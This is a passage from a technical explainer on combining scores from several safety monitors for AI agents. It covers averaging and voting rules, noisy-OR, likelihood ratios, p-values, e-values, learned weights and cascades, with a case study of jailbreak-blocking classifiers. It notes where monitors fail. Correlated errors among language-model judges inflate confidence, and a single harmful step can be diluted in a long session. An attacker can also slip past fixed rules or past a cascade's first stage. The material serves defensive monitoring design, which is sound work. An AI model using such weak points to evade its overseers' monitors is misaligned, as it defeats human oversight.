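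The effect of padding on top-k depends on how the designer sets k. If k is a fixed number, one score of 0.9 among zeros gives 0.9/k, however many zeros there are. For k = 2 the result is 0.45, which is below an alarm threshold of 0.5 but above one of 0.4, at any length. If k is a share of the windows, padding lowers the result again. With the top 10%, rounded up, k rises from 1 to 2 at the eleventh window and the result falls from 0.90 to 0.45.

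Softmax weighting averages all the scores but gives higher ones more weight. Each score s_i gets a weight proportional to e^(βs_i), where the designer chooses β. At β = 0 the result is the mean, and as β grows it approaches the maximum. With β = 5, case A scores 0.86 and case B scores 0.51. At the same β, if one window scores 0.9 and the rest score zero, the combined score falls below a threshold of 0.5 once there are 74 windows in total.

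Softmax weighting can lower the combined score when one of the input scores rises, which cannot happen with power means with p of 1 or more. If case A's historical score rises from 0.10 to 0.30, its combined score falls from 0.858 to 0.846, because the higher historical score takes more weight away from the 0.90 score. An investigator would have trouble explaining why new evidence against an account lowered its risk score.

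Voting counts how many monitors cross their own thresholds. If an alarm requires three votes in the ten-monitor example, a threshold of 1.67 for each monitor keeps false alarms at 1% overall. About 4.75% of each monitor's harmless scores cross that threshold. This rule catches 6% of attacks that raise one score by 3, 27% of those that raise three scores by 1.73, and 48% of those that raise all ten by 1. It is slightly better than the maximum and the mean when three monitors respond, which is the case it was designed for. It does worse than the mean in the other two cases because a vote records only that a score crossed the threshold, so a score of 1.7 counts as much as a score of 5. But one faulty monitor cannot raise an alarm by itself.

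Designers can also nest these rules. An average of maximums takes the highest score in each group of monitors and averages the results. If ten monitors form five pairs, a monitor stuck at 0.95 can mask only the other monitor in its pair.

### Results from anomaly detection

The most direct experiment on an adjustable exponent uses the isolation forest, a common anomaly detector. An isolation forest builds many random decision trees, each of which keeps splitting the data until a point stands alone. Unusual points tend to stand alone after few splits, so a shallow depth is suspicious. The standard method averages a point's depths across the trees. Dhouib, Wilms and Boes (2023), in *Distribution and volume based scoring for Isolation Forests*, replaced that average with a power mean whose exponent is 1 − α. Increasing α from zero gives more weight to the shallowest depths, and at infinity only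 the shallowest one counts. This corresponds to moving from the mean to the maximum of the anomaly scores, because a lower depth means a higher anomaly score.

In an invented example, nine trees isolate one point at depth 8 and a tenth isolates it at depth 1, while all ten trees isolate a second point at depth 7. The average depths are 7.3 and 7, so the second point looks slightly more anomalous. With α = 2, the power mean is the harmonic mean, which gives 4.7 and 7. The order reverses, much as it does for cases A and B.

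Dhouib and colleagues built a test in which they expected the mean to perform poorly. They scattered 127 normal points evenly inside a ten-dimensional cube and put one anomaly just outside it along a single dimension. Few of the 100 trees happened to split in the right place to isolate the anomaly. Over a hundred runs, the standard forest, which averages over the trees, had a mean AUC of 0.78, and the version that used only the highest anomaly score from any tree reached 0.98.

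The advantage did not carry over to real data. On 34 benchmark datasets, settings of α from 0.5 to 2 were slightly better than the mean on average, while performance fell significantly towards the maximum end. Dhouib and colleagues also point out that changing α can reorder cases, which changing the threshold can't, so the small gain is a real change in the trade-off curve. Three monitors with different designs may behave quite differently from a forest, which has a hundred trees of the same design, many of them uninformative for any one point.

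Work on time series, such as heart recordings and server measurements, gives more support to averaging. Sylligardos, Paparrizos and colleagues (2025), in *MSAD*, describe averaging as more robust and less risky than taking the maximum or averaging maximums. But that judgement comes from earlier work, and their own experiments test only averages. On 497 test series, the plain average of 12 detectors was more accurate than any one of them.

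Their best system was a weighted mean of only four detectors. A neural network predicted which detectors would suit each series, and those predictions set the weights. The system's accuracy, on a measure based on precision and recall, was 1.9 times that of the plain average. On types of data absent from training, selecting detectors this way took much less computation than the plain average but did only about as well, which is a reason to be careful with fitted weights when future attacks may look new. Liu, Lee and Paparrizos (2025), in *TSB-AutoAD*, also found that combining the scores of all candidate detectors was accurate and robust but took a lot of computation. More than half of the 70 automated selection and combination methods they tested did no better than picking a detector at random.

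The best recent head-to-head test of the maximum and the mean comes from particle physics. In *Ensemble Learning with Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Models for New Physics Searches*, Alves, Almeida and Pimentel (2026) combined about 20 anomaly detectors to look for seven kinds of rare event in simulated collisions. Each test set had one such event for every 200 background events. They ranked the combination methods by AUC and by how steady each method's rank was across the kinds of event. The mean, the median, the average of maximums and two rules that average the detectors' rankings of the events usually made the top five, but the maximum never did.

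The maximum did better when Alves and colleagues measured recall at a fixed false-positive rate, entering the top five at rates of 10% and 1%. AUC also counts thresholds that no operator would use. With 20 detectors, the highest score for an ordinary event is mostly due to chance, which probably scrambles the middle of the ranking more than the top. A poor AUC is therefore not a good reason for an operator who reviews 1% of sessions to reject the maximum.

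The maximum also came first on a second physics benchmark, where the leading entries combined two kinds of neural-network detector after min-max scaling. The mean of the same two detectors came second. The maximum may have done well partly because there were few detectors. If two monitors have independent standard normal scores, the maximum's threshold for a 1% false-positive rate is 2.58, not much above the 2.33 for one monitor. The maximum then catches 67% of attacks that raise one score by 3, compared with 42% for the mean.

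That benchmark also included the minimum, which is the power mean as p goes to minus infinity and raises an alarm only if every detector does. It came fourth with the same two detectors. Alves and colleagues note that the minimum of four detectors was the best combination in an earlier search for supersymmetric particles. The minimum would give Case A a score of 0.10, and it looks like a poor choice for monitoring because an attacker has to fool only one monitor.

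In Alves and colleagues' main experiment, combining detectors seldom beat the best single detector for a given kind of event. But the best detector changed from one kind of event to another, and the combination performed more steadily across them. That steadiness is useful in a search for unknown physics, where nobody can know in advance which detector to use. Operators looking for new kinds of misuse have much the same problem.

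### A mean with an override

An override keeps the mean for ordinary cases and adds a condition that forces an alarm. *How to spot outliers* (Peysakhovich and Sieradzki, 2026) describes a detector of this type, built to find errors in a bank's daily risk calculations. It converts each method's score to a percentile and takes a weighted mean. The result is green below 0.70, amber from 0.70 up to 0.95, and red at 0.95 or above. If three or more methods are individually red, the overall result is red whatever the mean is. This condition is meant to stop the average from diluting strong signals that several methods share.

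Suppose five equally weighted methods give 0.97, 0.97, 0.97, 0.30 and 0.20. The mean is 0.68, which is green, even though three of the scores are close to 1. The override turns the result red. It would not change the result for scores of 1.00, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.20, whose mean is 0.36, because only one method is red. With three windows, the same condition would require all three to be red, so it could never help in case A.

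The system has a second override that needs only one signal, a filter that checks whether a value is identical to the previous day's. A repeated value usually means that a data feed has frozen. The statistical methods detected none of these errors, since yesterday's value looks normal today. The filter caught all of them without a false alarm, so it can safely overrule everything else. Few AI monitors are that reliable, but a fixed rule that flags a known stolen password or a forbidden command might be.

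Peysakhovich and Sieradzki inserted eight kinds of artificial error into real records of 183 trades. Their system's F1 score ranged from 61% to 75% across datasets, compared with 51% to 66% for the best single method. Much of this came from choosing the methods and weights, which added 10 to 35 points over an equal-weight average of every method. On the most volatile data, requiring 75% of the methods to vote for an alarm worked better than the weighted mean with its override. These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers tuned and tested the system on the same labelled errors. They report results for the whole system, so its advantage over single methods can't be credited to the override.

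The ten-monitor example gives a rough idea of what an override on a single score could add. Suppose the operator allows the mean to raise false alarms in 0.5% of harmless sessions and the maximum in another 0.5%, so the total can't exceed 1%. The mean's threshold rises from 0.74 to 0.81, and any score above 3.29 triggers the override. This combination catches at least 39% of attacks that raise one score by 3, and at least 72% of attacks that raise all ten by 1. Each figure is about 8 points below that of the better single rule for that attack. The maximum alone would fall 63 points below the mean on the spread-out attack, and the mean alone would fall 39 points below the maximum on the concentrated one.

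A mean threshold of 0.48 and an override at 0.85 would raise an alarm for both invented accounts. The reviewer can't tell from the combined alarm which account to open first, so the system should record which condition triggered it. An override alarm from the fast window, as in case A, could then go to a queue that someone checks within minutes.

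## Noisy-OR and other rules that accumulate evidence

If three monitors each report 0.5, the maximum and every power mean are also 0.5. A reviewer might reasonably worry more about three warnings than about one if they come from separate observations. Noisy-OR, summed log-likelihood ratios and several methods for combining p-values let evidence from multiple monitors accumulate. These methods work well when the monitors' errors are independent, but can be far too confident when they aren't.

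### How noisy-OR works

The formula is

R = 1 − Π(1 − q_i s_i)

Here s_i is the score of signal i, q_i is that signal's reliability, and Π is the product over all signals. Scores and reliabilities run from 0 to 1. Each factor 1 − q_i s_i is the chance that signal i is a false lead, so the product is the chance that all the signals are false leads, and R is the chance that at least one is genuine. If every reliability is 1 and every score is 0 or 1, this is an ordinary OR.

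With every q_i set to 1, case A scores 1 − 0.10 × 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.94 and case B scores 1 − 0.55 × 0.50 × 0.45 = 0.88. Case A, the sudden incident, still ranks first, but by much less than under the maximum, which gave 0.90 and 0.55. The order reverses if the operator trusts the fast monitor least and sets the reliabilities to 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 for the fast, session and historical windows. Case A then scores 0.62 and case B 0.77.

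An optional leak term, q_0, covers harm that none of the monitors would pick up:

R = 1 − (1 − q_0) Π(1 − q_i s_i)

With a leak of 0.01, a session in which every monitor reports zero scores 0.01 instead of 0.

The rule comes from work on belief networks, diagrams that link causes to effects and attach probabilities to the links. Pearl (1986), in *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks*, listed the noisy OR gate among the common structures in such networks. Provan (2013), in *Abstraction in Belief Networks*, also credits Peng and Reggia, who proposed it independently the same year.

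Noisy-OR originally appealed to people because experts had to estimate fewer numbers. In Henrion's *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network* (2013), a plant pathologist estimated what makes apple trees grow too late in the season. With three possible causes, a full table needed eight probabilities, while noisy-OR with a leak needed only four. The expert put the chance of late growth at 0.8 after late pruning, 0.6 after a warm autumn and 0.1 with no listed cause (the leak). The calculation removes the leak from the 0.8 and the 0.6, because both already include growth from unlisted causes, and then gives 0.91 for pruning and a warm autumn together, close to the expert's own estimate of 0.9.

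The notation for this formula varies between sources. In *A Generalization of the Noisy-Or Model* (2013), for example, q_i is the probability that a link fails, which is the opposite of its meaning here.

### What the scores have to mean

The formula calculates the chance of late growth from two of its causes, pruning and warm weather. With monitors, the harmful act is usually the cause and the alert is the effect, which affects whether R is a probability of anything.

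R is a probability if each s_i is the calibrated probability that a different event happened, each q_i is the probability that this event would be enough to make the session harmful, and all of these events are independent. Suppose one monitor gives a 10% chance that an agent stole passwords and another gives a 20% chance that it deleted backups. If either act would certainly make the session harmful and the two are independent, the chance of harm is 1 − 0.90 × 0.80 = 28%. But if agents that steal passwords always delete backups too, the chance of harm is only 20%.

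More often, all the monitors estimate the probability of the same event, such as the session being harmful. Each calibrated score already includes the base rate, so noisy-OR counts the base rate once per monitor. Suppose 1% of sessions are harmful and a hundred monitors find no evidence either way, so each correctly outputs 0.01. Noisy-OR gives 0.63, although the chance of harm is still 1%.

Noisy-OR also can't use evidence of innocence. A score of zero multiplies the product by 1, so it doesn't change the result, however reliable the monitor is. *The Certainty-Factor Model* (Heckerman, 2016) discusses a related problem with a burglar alarm that earthquakes can also set off. A radio report of an earthquake makes it more likely that the alarm really is ringing, but less likely that there has been a burglary. Similarly, a signed contract for a security test should make a customer's hacking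 commands less worrying, but an operator who uses noisy-OR has to account for the contract outside the formula.

### Long sessions and repeated evidence

If an agent takes a hundred harmless steps and a monitor scores each one 0.02, noisy-OR gives a combined score of 1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87. After a thousand such steps, the combined score is almost exactly 1.

The arithmetic would be right if every step had an independent 2% chance of being harmful, since a hundred steps would then contain two harmful ones on average. But 0.02 may just be the lowest score the monitor tends to give. If the true chance is 1 in 100,000 per step, the correct answer for a hundred steps is 0.1%. Lowering the reliability to q_i = 0.01 reduces the combined score of the hundred harmless steps to 0.02, but a step that scores 0.95 then adds less than 0.01. The operator needs to convert the scores so that ordinary ones fall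 close to zero and high ones stay high.

Raising the alarm threshold for long sessions helps a little. But one step at 0.9 changes the noisy-OR product as much as 114 steps at 0.02 do, so ordinary differences in session length can easily hide a single high-scoring step.

The formula also fails when several monitors react to one event. Three monitors that each report 0.5 give a combined score of 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875, but if all three reacted to the same command, the chance that it was harmful may still be 0.5. Heckerman gives the example of radio, television and newspaper reports that the Chernobyl disaster killed thousands of people. Together, the reports are strong evidence until the listener learns that all three relied on one telephone interview.

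The overlap can be partial. Suppose two monitors each report a finding from the same summary of a transcript, and the summary is accurate half the time. When it is accurate, each finding has an independent 80% chance of being real; otherwise neither is real. Each finding alone has a 40% chance of being real, so noisy-OR gives a probability of 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 that at least one is. The correct figure is 0.5 × (1 − 0.2²) = 0.48, because both findings depend on the same summary. Provan derived this kind of overestimate for medical networks in which several diseases produce a symptom through a shared intermediate condition.

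### Adding log-likelihood ratios

Bayes' theorem gives a rule that handles the base rate and evidence of innocence correctly. As Henrion writes it for one piece of evidence, the new log-odds are the old log-odds plus the log of the likelihood ratio. For several independent monitors this becomes

log-odds of harm = prior log-odds + Σ ln λ_i

where λ_i is the likelihood ratio of monitor i's score.

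Suppose 1 session in 1,000 is harmful. The prior odds are 1 to 999, so the log odds are −6.91. If a monitor reports a score with a likelihood ratio of 20, the log odds rise by 3.00 to −3.91, a probability of about 2%. A second, independent score with the same likelihood ratio raises them to −0.92, or about 29%. But if the second monitor only repeats the first, the probability stays at about 2%. A score with a likelihood ratio of 1/20 would subtract 3.00 from the log odds, whereas noisy-OR cannot count a score as evidence against harm.

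For incriminating evidence, noisy-OR can be equivalent to multiplying likelihood ratios. MYCIN, a medical expert system from the 1970s, combined two positive "certainty factors" a and b as a + b − ab, which is noisy-OR with two signals. Heckerman proved that this rule follows from Bayes' theorem if each factor equals 1 − 1/λ, where λ is the evidence's likelihood ratio, and the pieces of evidence are independent within true cases and within false cases. A likelihood ratio of 20 becomes a score of 0.95, and two such scores combine to 0.9975, which correctly corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 400. But the score leaves out the base rate, and at a base rate of about 1 in 1,000 the probability of harm is only 29%. An operator could therefore use these scores to rank cases that share a base rate, but not as probabilities of harm.

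If the monitors are partly dependent, the answer falls between 2% and 29%. An exact correction exists when the scores are normally distributed, the monitors are equally accurate, and every pair has the same correlation ρ within both the harmless and the harmful cases. With n monitors, the operator divides the summed log-likelihood ratios by 1 + (n − 1)ρ before adding the prior log-odds. For the two monitors above, a correlation of 0.5 lowers the answer from 29% to about 5%. For other score distributions, this correction is only approximate.

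Monitors can break the independence condition even if they share no data or design. Heckerman points out that evidence can be independent within each specific hypothesis without being independent within a broad category. Suppose half of all harmful sessions involve hacking and half involve biological weapons. One monitor flags 80% of the hacking sessions and 1% of everything else, and a second does the same for biological weapons. Each flag has a likelihood ratio of 40.5. Multiplying the two ratios gives about 1,640, which would raise a prior of 1 in 1,000 to 62%. The true ratio is 80 and the probability is 7%, because a session of either harmful kind seldom sets off both monitors. The operator can avoid this mistake by calculating the probability of each kind of harm separately and then adding the results.

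### P-values when monitors depend on one another

Likelihood ratios require harmful examples. Operators who lack such examples can combine p-values instead, which tests whether the p-values, taken together, would be unusual for a harmless case.

Fisher's method multiplies the p-values. For K independent monitors, the quantity −2 Σ ln p_i follows a chi-squared distribution with 2K degrees of freedom in harmless cases, and the operator uses this distribution to find the combined p-value. Three p-values of 0.05 combine to 0.006, so weak signals accumulate quickly. If the three monitors are copies of one another, however, the correct combined p-value is still 0.05. An operator who sets the alarm at a combined p-value of 0.01 would then get false alarms in about 6% of harmless cases.

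Wilson (2020), in *Generalized mean p-values for combining dependent tests*, distinguishes Fisher's method from Brown's and Bonferroni's. Brown's method uses a specific model of the dependence between tests. The Bonferroni method multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of monitors and is valid under any dependence.

Averages of p-values can have the same guarantee. Vovk and Wang (2018), in *Combining p-values via averaging*, give the multipliers that make them valid however the monitors depend on one another:

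- **Arithmetic mean:** multiply by 2.
- **Geometric mean:** multiply by e, about 2.72.
- **Harmonic mean:** multiply by e ln K, for more than two monitors. With ten or more, 2 ln K is enough.

These are power means with exponents of 1, 0 and −1. Lower p-values are more suspicious, so lowering the exponent gives more weight to the most suspicious monitor. The table applies each method to two invented sets of p-values from three monitors.

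| Method | Condition | 0.001, 0.20, 0.60 | 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher | Independence | 0.006 | 0.002 |
| Bonferroni | None | 0.003 | 0.06 |
| Arithmetic mean × 2 | None | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| Geometric mean × e | None | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Harmonic mean × e ln K | None | 0.009 | 0.08 |

The guarantee makes the combined p-value much larger when the monitors agree. Fisher's method turns three p-values of 0.02 to 0.04 into 0.002, while no other method in the table gets below 0.06. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because three monitors that all report 0.03 might be copies of one another, so a rule that is valid under any dependence can't return less than 0.03.

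In Wilson's simulations, averages with these worst-case guarantees usually detected fewer real effects than Bonferroni. Looser thresholds, which Wilson calculated by assuming independence, detected more. But with 1,000 tests and a 1% target, worst-case dependence raises the false positive rate to 6.2% for the harmonic mean and 96% for the arithmetic mean. Wilson therefore favours the harmonic mean with the looser threshold, or a similar method by Simes, as a compromise.

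Some users skip the adjustment and treat the harmonic mean itself as a p-value. In *Sub-uniformity of harmonic mean p-values*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) proved that this gives too many false positives at every threshold, even when the tests are independent. For independent tests, the argument compares the harmonic mean with Simes's method, which sorts the K p-values, multiplies the k-th smallest by K/k and takes the lowest result. Simes's method gives exactly the intended false positive rate for independent tests, and the harmonic mean is never higher than Simes's p-value, so it gives at least as many false positives. For example, with p-values of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, Simes's method gives 0.04 and the harmonic mean is 0.028. The required adjustment grows with the number of p-values, so no constant multiplier works for every number of monitors. Chen and colleagues recommend Simes's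 method or the Cauchy combination, both of which are valid under several forms of dependence.

### E-values

An e-value is a non-negative number that averages at most 1 over harmless cases. High values are suspicious, and at most 5% of harmless cases can reach 20, since otherwise the average would exceed 1. A likelihood ratio is an e-value if the operator knows how scores are distributed in harmless cases.

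The average of several e-values is a valid e-value even if they are dependent, because each has a mean of at most 1 on harmless sessions, and so does their average. The product of dependent e-values may not be valid. Suppose a monitor gives an e-value of 20 to 5% of harmless sessions and 0 to the rest. Multiplying its output by that of an exact copy gives 400 for the same 5% of sessions. A valid e-value can reach 400 in at most 0.25% of harmless sessions, so an operator who sets the alarm threshold at 400 would get twenty times as many false alarms as expected. Averaging the two copies gives the original e-value, which is still valid.

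Multiplying e-values is safe if they are independent. It is also safe when they arrive in sequence, if each new e-value averages at most 1 over harmless cases given everything that came before it. An operator can then update the product after every step of a run and raise an alarm if it ever reaches 1,000. At most 0.1% of harmless runs will trigger the alarm, however long they last. This condition is hard to meet in practice, because the operator has to know how a harmless agent's next score depends on its earlier ones.

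Multiplying can also hide a single harmful act. If one step in a run has an e-value of 2,000 and each of the 99 others has 0.5, the product is practically zero, while the average is about 20. The average is the correct likelihood ratio if exactly one step is harmful, each of the hundred is equally likely to be that step, and the steps are otherwise independent. The product is correct if either every step is harmful or none is.

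Operators who have only p-values can convert them to e-values, for instance with e = 1/(2√p), but the conversion loses some sensitivity. A p-value of 0.01 becomes an e-value of 5, and an e-value of 20 requires a p-value of about 0.0006.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a software experiment by Knight and Leveson in which independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. It also cites newer work in which a majority vote among five AI-written versions of a program improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent.

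Language models often choose the same wrong answer too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed the answers of over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. Models with the same developer or basic design shared more errors. More accurate models did too, even after the researchers allowed for these factors. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable, and that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, after controlling for accuracy. This suggests that a monitor may be too lenient towards an agent built on a similar model.

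A rule that accumulates evidence can overstate how much agreement is worth when the monitors tend to make the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether one followed from the other. Each model was right about 68% of the time. If their errors were independent, a unanimous verdict would be right about 99.99% of the time, and noisy-OR with nine scores of 0.68 gives nearly the same figure. The unanimous verdicts were actually right 90.9% of the time, so about 1 in 11 was wrong instead of less than 1 in 10,000. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item on average.

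Kohli estimates that the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, using the formula n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The correction for summed log-likelihood ratios has the same denominator. As n grows, the result approaches 1/ρ, so adding more judges of the same kind soon stops helping.

Newer, more accurate models also make correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independence would predict. By the formula above, the three are equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. If three monitors each reported a likelihood ratio of 20,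 assuming independence would raise a prior of 1 in 1,000 to 89%. Correcting for a correlation of 0.56 gives about 6.5%, though this figure is rough because correlation between errors isn't the same as correlation between scores.

Adding five small open-weight judges to six frontier judges raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8 on the main dataset. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right only 91.5% of the time there, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models alone. A weak monitor can provide independent evidence and still make the combined verdict less accurate if its vote counts as much as a strong monitor's. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) similarly reported 84.3% accuracy for a majority vote of 15 models and 90.5% for the best single model.

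Most of these experiments tested question answering or quality judgements. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested monitors that decide whether to block an AI agent's action before it runs. The data included 560 actions that the monitors should block. Four of the monitors were language models, and another was a set of 174 fixed rules that searched the action's text for dangerous patterns.

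| Pair of monitors | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and one language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

If an alarm from either monitor blocks the action, noisy-OR also predicts the pair's recall from each monitor's own recall. The prediction was accurate for the rules paired with the language model, but the two language models together had almost five times as many misses as predicted.

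A monitor's accuracy alone was a poor guide to how much it added to a panel. For each of the four possible panels of three language models, Yang counted the actions that the panel let through but a new monitor stopped. Across all four panels, the fixed rules stopped 86 and the fourth language model stopped 22, counting a referral to a human as a miss. If a referral counts as a catch, the totals become 31 and 21, so the advantage of the rules depends heavily on whether anyone reviews the referrals. An extra pack of rules for cloud services reduced the rule set's own misses by 20% but stopped nothing that the panels had let through.

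This test included no attacker who adapted to the monitors. An attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matches none of them. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in a collection from unfamiliar areas. The cause of the shared errors is also uncertain. Some actions may be hard for any monitor, and Yang's estimates of how much this explains range from 32% to 62%, depending on the method.

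A low measured correlation doesn't always mean that monitors are independent. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) included a guard model that blocked 96% of the attacks on one target. The guard model failed so rarely that its measured correlation with every other safeguard was close to zero, whether or not they shared weaknesses. To judge independence from the correlation, an operator needs attacks that get past each monitor reasonably often.

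Until an operator has such data, grouping similar monitors before applying noisy-OR is safer. Suppose three language-model judges and a set of fixed rules each give a score of 0.5. Treating all four as independent gives 0.94. Combining the highest judge score with the rules' score gives 0.75. This method discards any real agreement among the judges, but it prevents one mistake shared by three closely related models from producing a near-certain alarm.

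## Learning the combination from labelled data

Grouping similar monitors by hand, as in the last example, requires guessing which ones share errors. An operator with labelled examples of both harmful and harmless cases can instead measure how the scores vary together and fit the combination to that data.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933) sets the limit on what such a fit can achieve. Among all rules with the same false-positive rate, the one with the highest recall raises an alarm when the likelihood ratio is above a threshold. With several monitors, this is the likelihood ratio of all the scores taken jointly.

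Suppose two monitors, A and B, report only "high" or "low".

| Reports | Share of harmless cases | Share of harmful cases | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both high | 1% | 40% | 40 |
| Only A high | 5% | 30% | 6 |
| Only B high | 4% | 10% | 2.5 |
| Both low | 90% | 20% | 0.2 |

If the operator can accept a false-positive rate of 6%, the best rule flags the cases in the top two rows and catches 70% of the harmful ones. A row's likelihood ratio is the recall gained by flagging it divided by the increase in the false-positive rate, so the operator should flag rows in descending order of ratio. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) proves the same result for continuous scores, where moving the threshold on the likelihood ratio traces out the best possible ROC curve.

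*Know When to Abstain* (2025), which applies the lemma to classifiers that may decline to answer, notes that any increasing function of the likelihood ratio works equally well. Such a function leaves the cases in the same order, and only the order matters. Averaging two log-likelihood ratios therefore gives the same alarms as adding them, if the operator halves the threshold.

The lemma assumes that both distributions are known, as *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) states explicitly, but an operator has only samples. Five monitors that each score from 1 to 10 can produce 100,000 combinations, and most of them will never appear among the labelled attacks. Practical methods estimate the likelihood ratio for the missing combinations by assuming something about its shape.

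### A worked example with two monitors

Logistic regression assumes that the log-odds of harm are a weighted sum of the scores plus a constant. Software finds the weights that make the observed labels most probable.

Suppose an activation probe and a language-model judge both score sessions, on scales where harmless sessions have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Harmful sessions score 2 points higher on the probe and 1 point higher on the judge, with the same spread, and all the scores are normally distributed. If the two monitors' errors are independent, logistic regression on a large balanced set will arrive at

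log-odds = 2 × probe + 1 × judge − 2.5

A session with a probe score of 2.5 and a judge score of 1.5 has log-odds of 4, or a 98% chance of being harmful in the balanced set. If 1 session in 1,000 is harmful, the same scores give a chance of about 5%.

The weights change if the errors are correlated. The table gives recall at a false-positive rate of 1%. The probe alone would catch 37% of attacks in every row.

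| Correlation | Probe weight | Judge weight | Recall, fitted weights | Recall, plain mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 46% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 37% | 28% |
| 0.8 | 3.3 | −1.7 | 46% | 23% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the judge's score adds nothing to the probe's, and averaging the two is worse than using the probe alone. At 0.8, the judge's weight is negative. Both monitors give overly high scores to the same harmless sessions, perhaps those full of security jargon, and in that case the judge's score mainly measures the jargon. Subtracting a fraction of the judge's score therefore removes part of the probe's error.

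Kernel density estimation can represent a likelihood ratio that rises and then falls, which logistic regression can't. It places a small smooth bump on every labelled case, adds up the bumps separately for harmful and harmless cases, and divides one total by the other. The bumps need to be wide enough to smooth over chance clusters in the data but narrow enough to preserve real patterns. The method suits two or three monitors, because the data it needs grows very quickly with the number of scores. A small decision tree can learn conditions such as "ignore the judge if the transcript is very short", and a small neural network can learn similar conditions with smoother boundaries.

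Attention can combine a varying number of scores, such as one per token. Kramár and colleagues' attention probes learn to calculate each token's weight from its activations, whereas the softmax weighting described earlier uses only the scores.

Stacking feeds several models' outputs into a final model. *Predicting Vulnerability to Malware Using Machine Learning Models* (2025) used boosted decision trees to combine the outputs of five models and predict which Windows computers would pick up malware. Training took over eight hours, and the stacked model was right for only 62.9% of test machines. *AI-based Prediction of Independent Construction Safety Outcomes from Universal Attributes* (2019) used logistic regression as the final model. One of its three input models gave only a label, which the researchers had to treat as complete certainty. A monitor that reports only alarms, without scores,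 similarly loses information before stacking begins.

The final model should learn from cases that the monitors did not train on. A monitor that has memorised its training cases will look nearly perfect on them, so the final model will give it far too much weight.

### Weighted logits at Anthropic

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned combination of two monitors that Anthropic built to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give harmful information despite its safeguards. One monitor is a linear probe on the protected model's activations, with its scores smoothed over neighbouring tokens. The other is a separate language model, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, that reads each reply together with the prompt.

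The team tested pairs of monitors on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The training data included no exchanges from these people. For each pair, the team took a weighted average of the two logits and set the threshold to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. The probe and the Haiku-based classifier together let through the fewest attacks, far fewer than either alone. Pairing that classifier with a smaller language model helped only a little. All three monitors learned from the same kind of data, but the probe's scores had a lower rank correlation with the Haiku-based classifier's scores than the smaller model's did.

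The researchers chose each pair's weights on the same test set they used for the results, so the reported attack rates are somewhat optimistic. The bias is probably small because each pair has only one weight to tune. Equal weights were also close to the best for the probe and the Haiku-based classifier, so most of the gain did not depend on tuning.

The deployed design uses

final logit = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

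If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the final logit is −0.25, so a strongly negative classifier score can outweigh a moderately positive probe score. The system calculates the final logit only for exchanges the probe has already flagged, about 5.5% of traffic. In a trial on a month of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the system would have refused 0.05% of queries.

People paid to attack the system made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious vulnerability, meaning an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. The previous version, which used two language models, had five in 569,000 attempts. The new system's rate is lower, at 0.005 per thousand attempts against 0.009, but this is weak evidence of an improvement, because at the old rate 198,000 attempts would produce at most one serious vulnerability almost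 half the time. The new system also refused slightly more real traffic, 0.050% against 0.036%, which might account for some of the difference in vulnerability rates. The reduction in computation is much clearer, at about eightfold.

### Cascades

That saving comes from a cascade, in which a monitor that uses little compute decides when to call one that uses more. In Anthropic's previous version, the first monitor used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If one call to the second monitor uses 1 unit of compute, the first uses 0.33 units per exchange and the second adds an average of 0.10. The first monitor therefore accounts for 77% of the total, and replacing it with a probe removes nearly all of that. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, had earlier shown that a probe could match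 a dedicated classifier 2% of the size of the protected model with almost no extra compute.

A cascade can't catch more attacks than its first stage flags, however good the second monitor is. If the probe sends 90% of attacks to the second monitor, which catches 95% of those, overall recall is 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5%. An attacker only has to evade the probe, because the second monitor never receives what the probe lets through. Designers therefore set the first threshold low. In the version with two language models, Anthropic's team set it to flag the vast majority of known attacks and left the second stage to clear the harmless exchanges.

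In the cascade that Kramár and colleagues built at Google, the probe has more influence on the result, because Gemini is called only when the probe's score falls between two thresholds. The probe decides all other cases alone. Recall therefore can't exceed the share of attacks that score above the lower threshold, and Gemini can't correct false alarms that score above the upper one.

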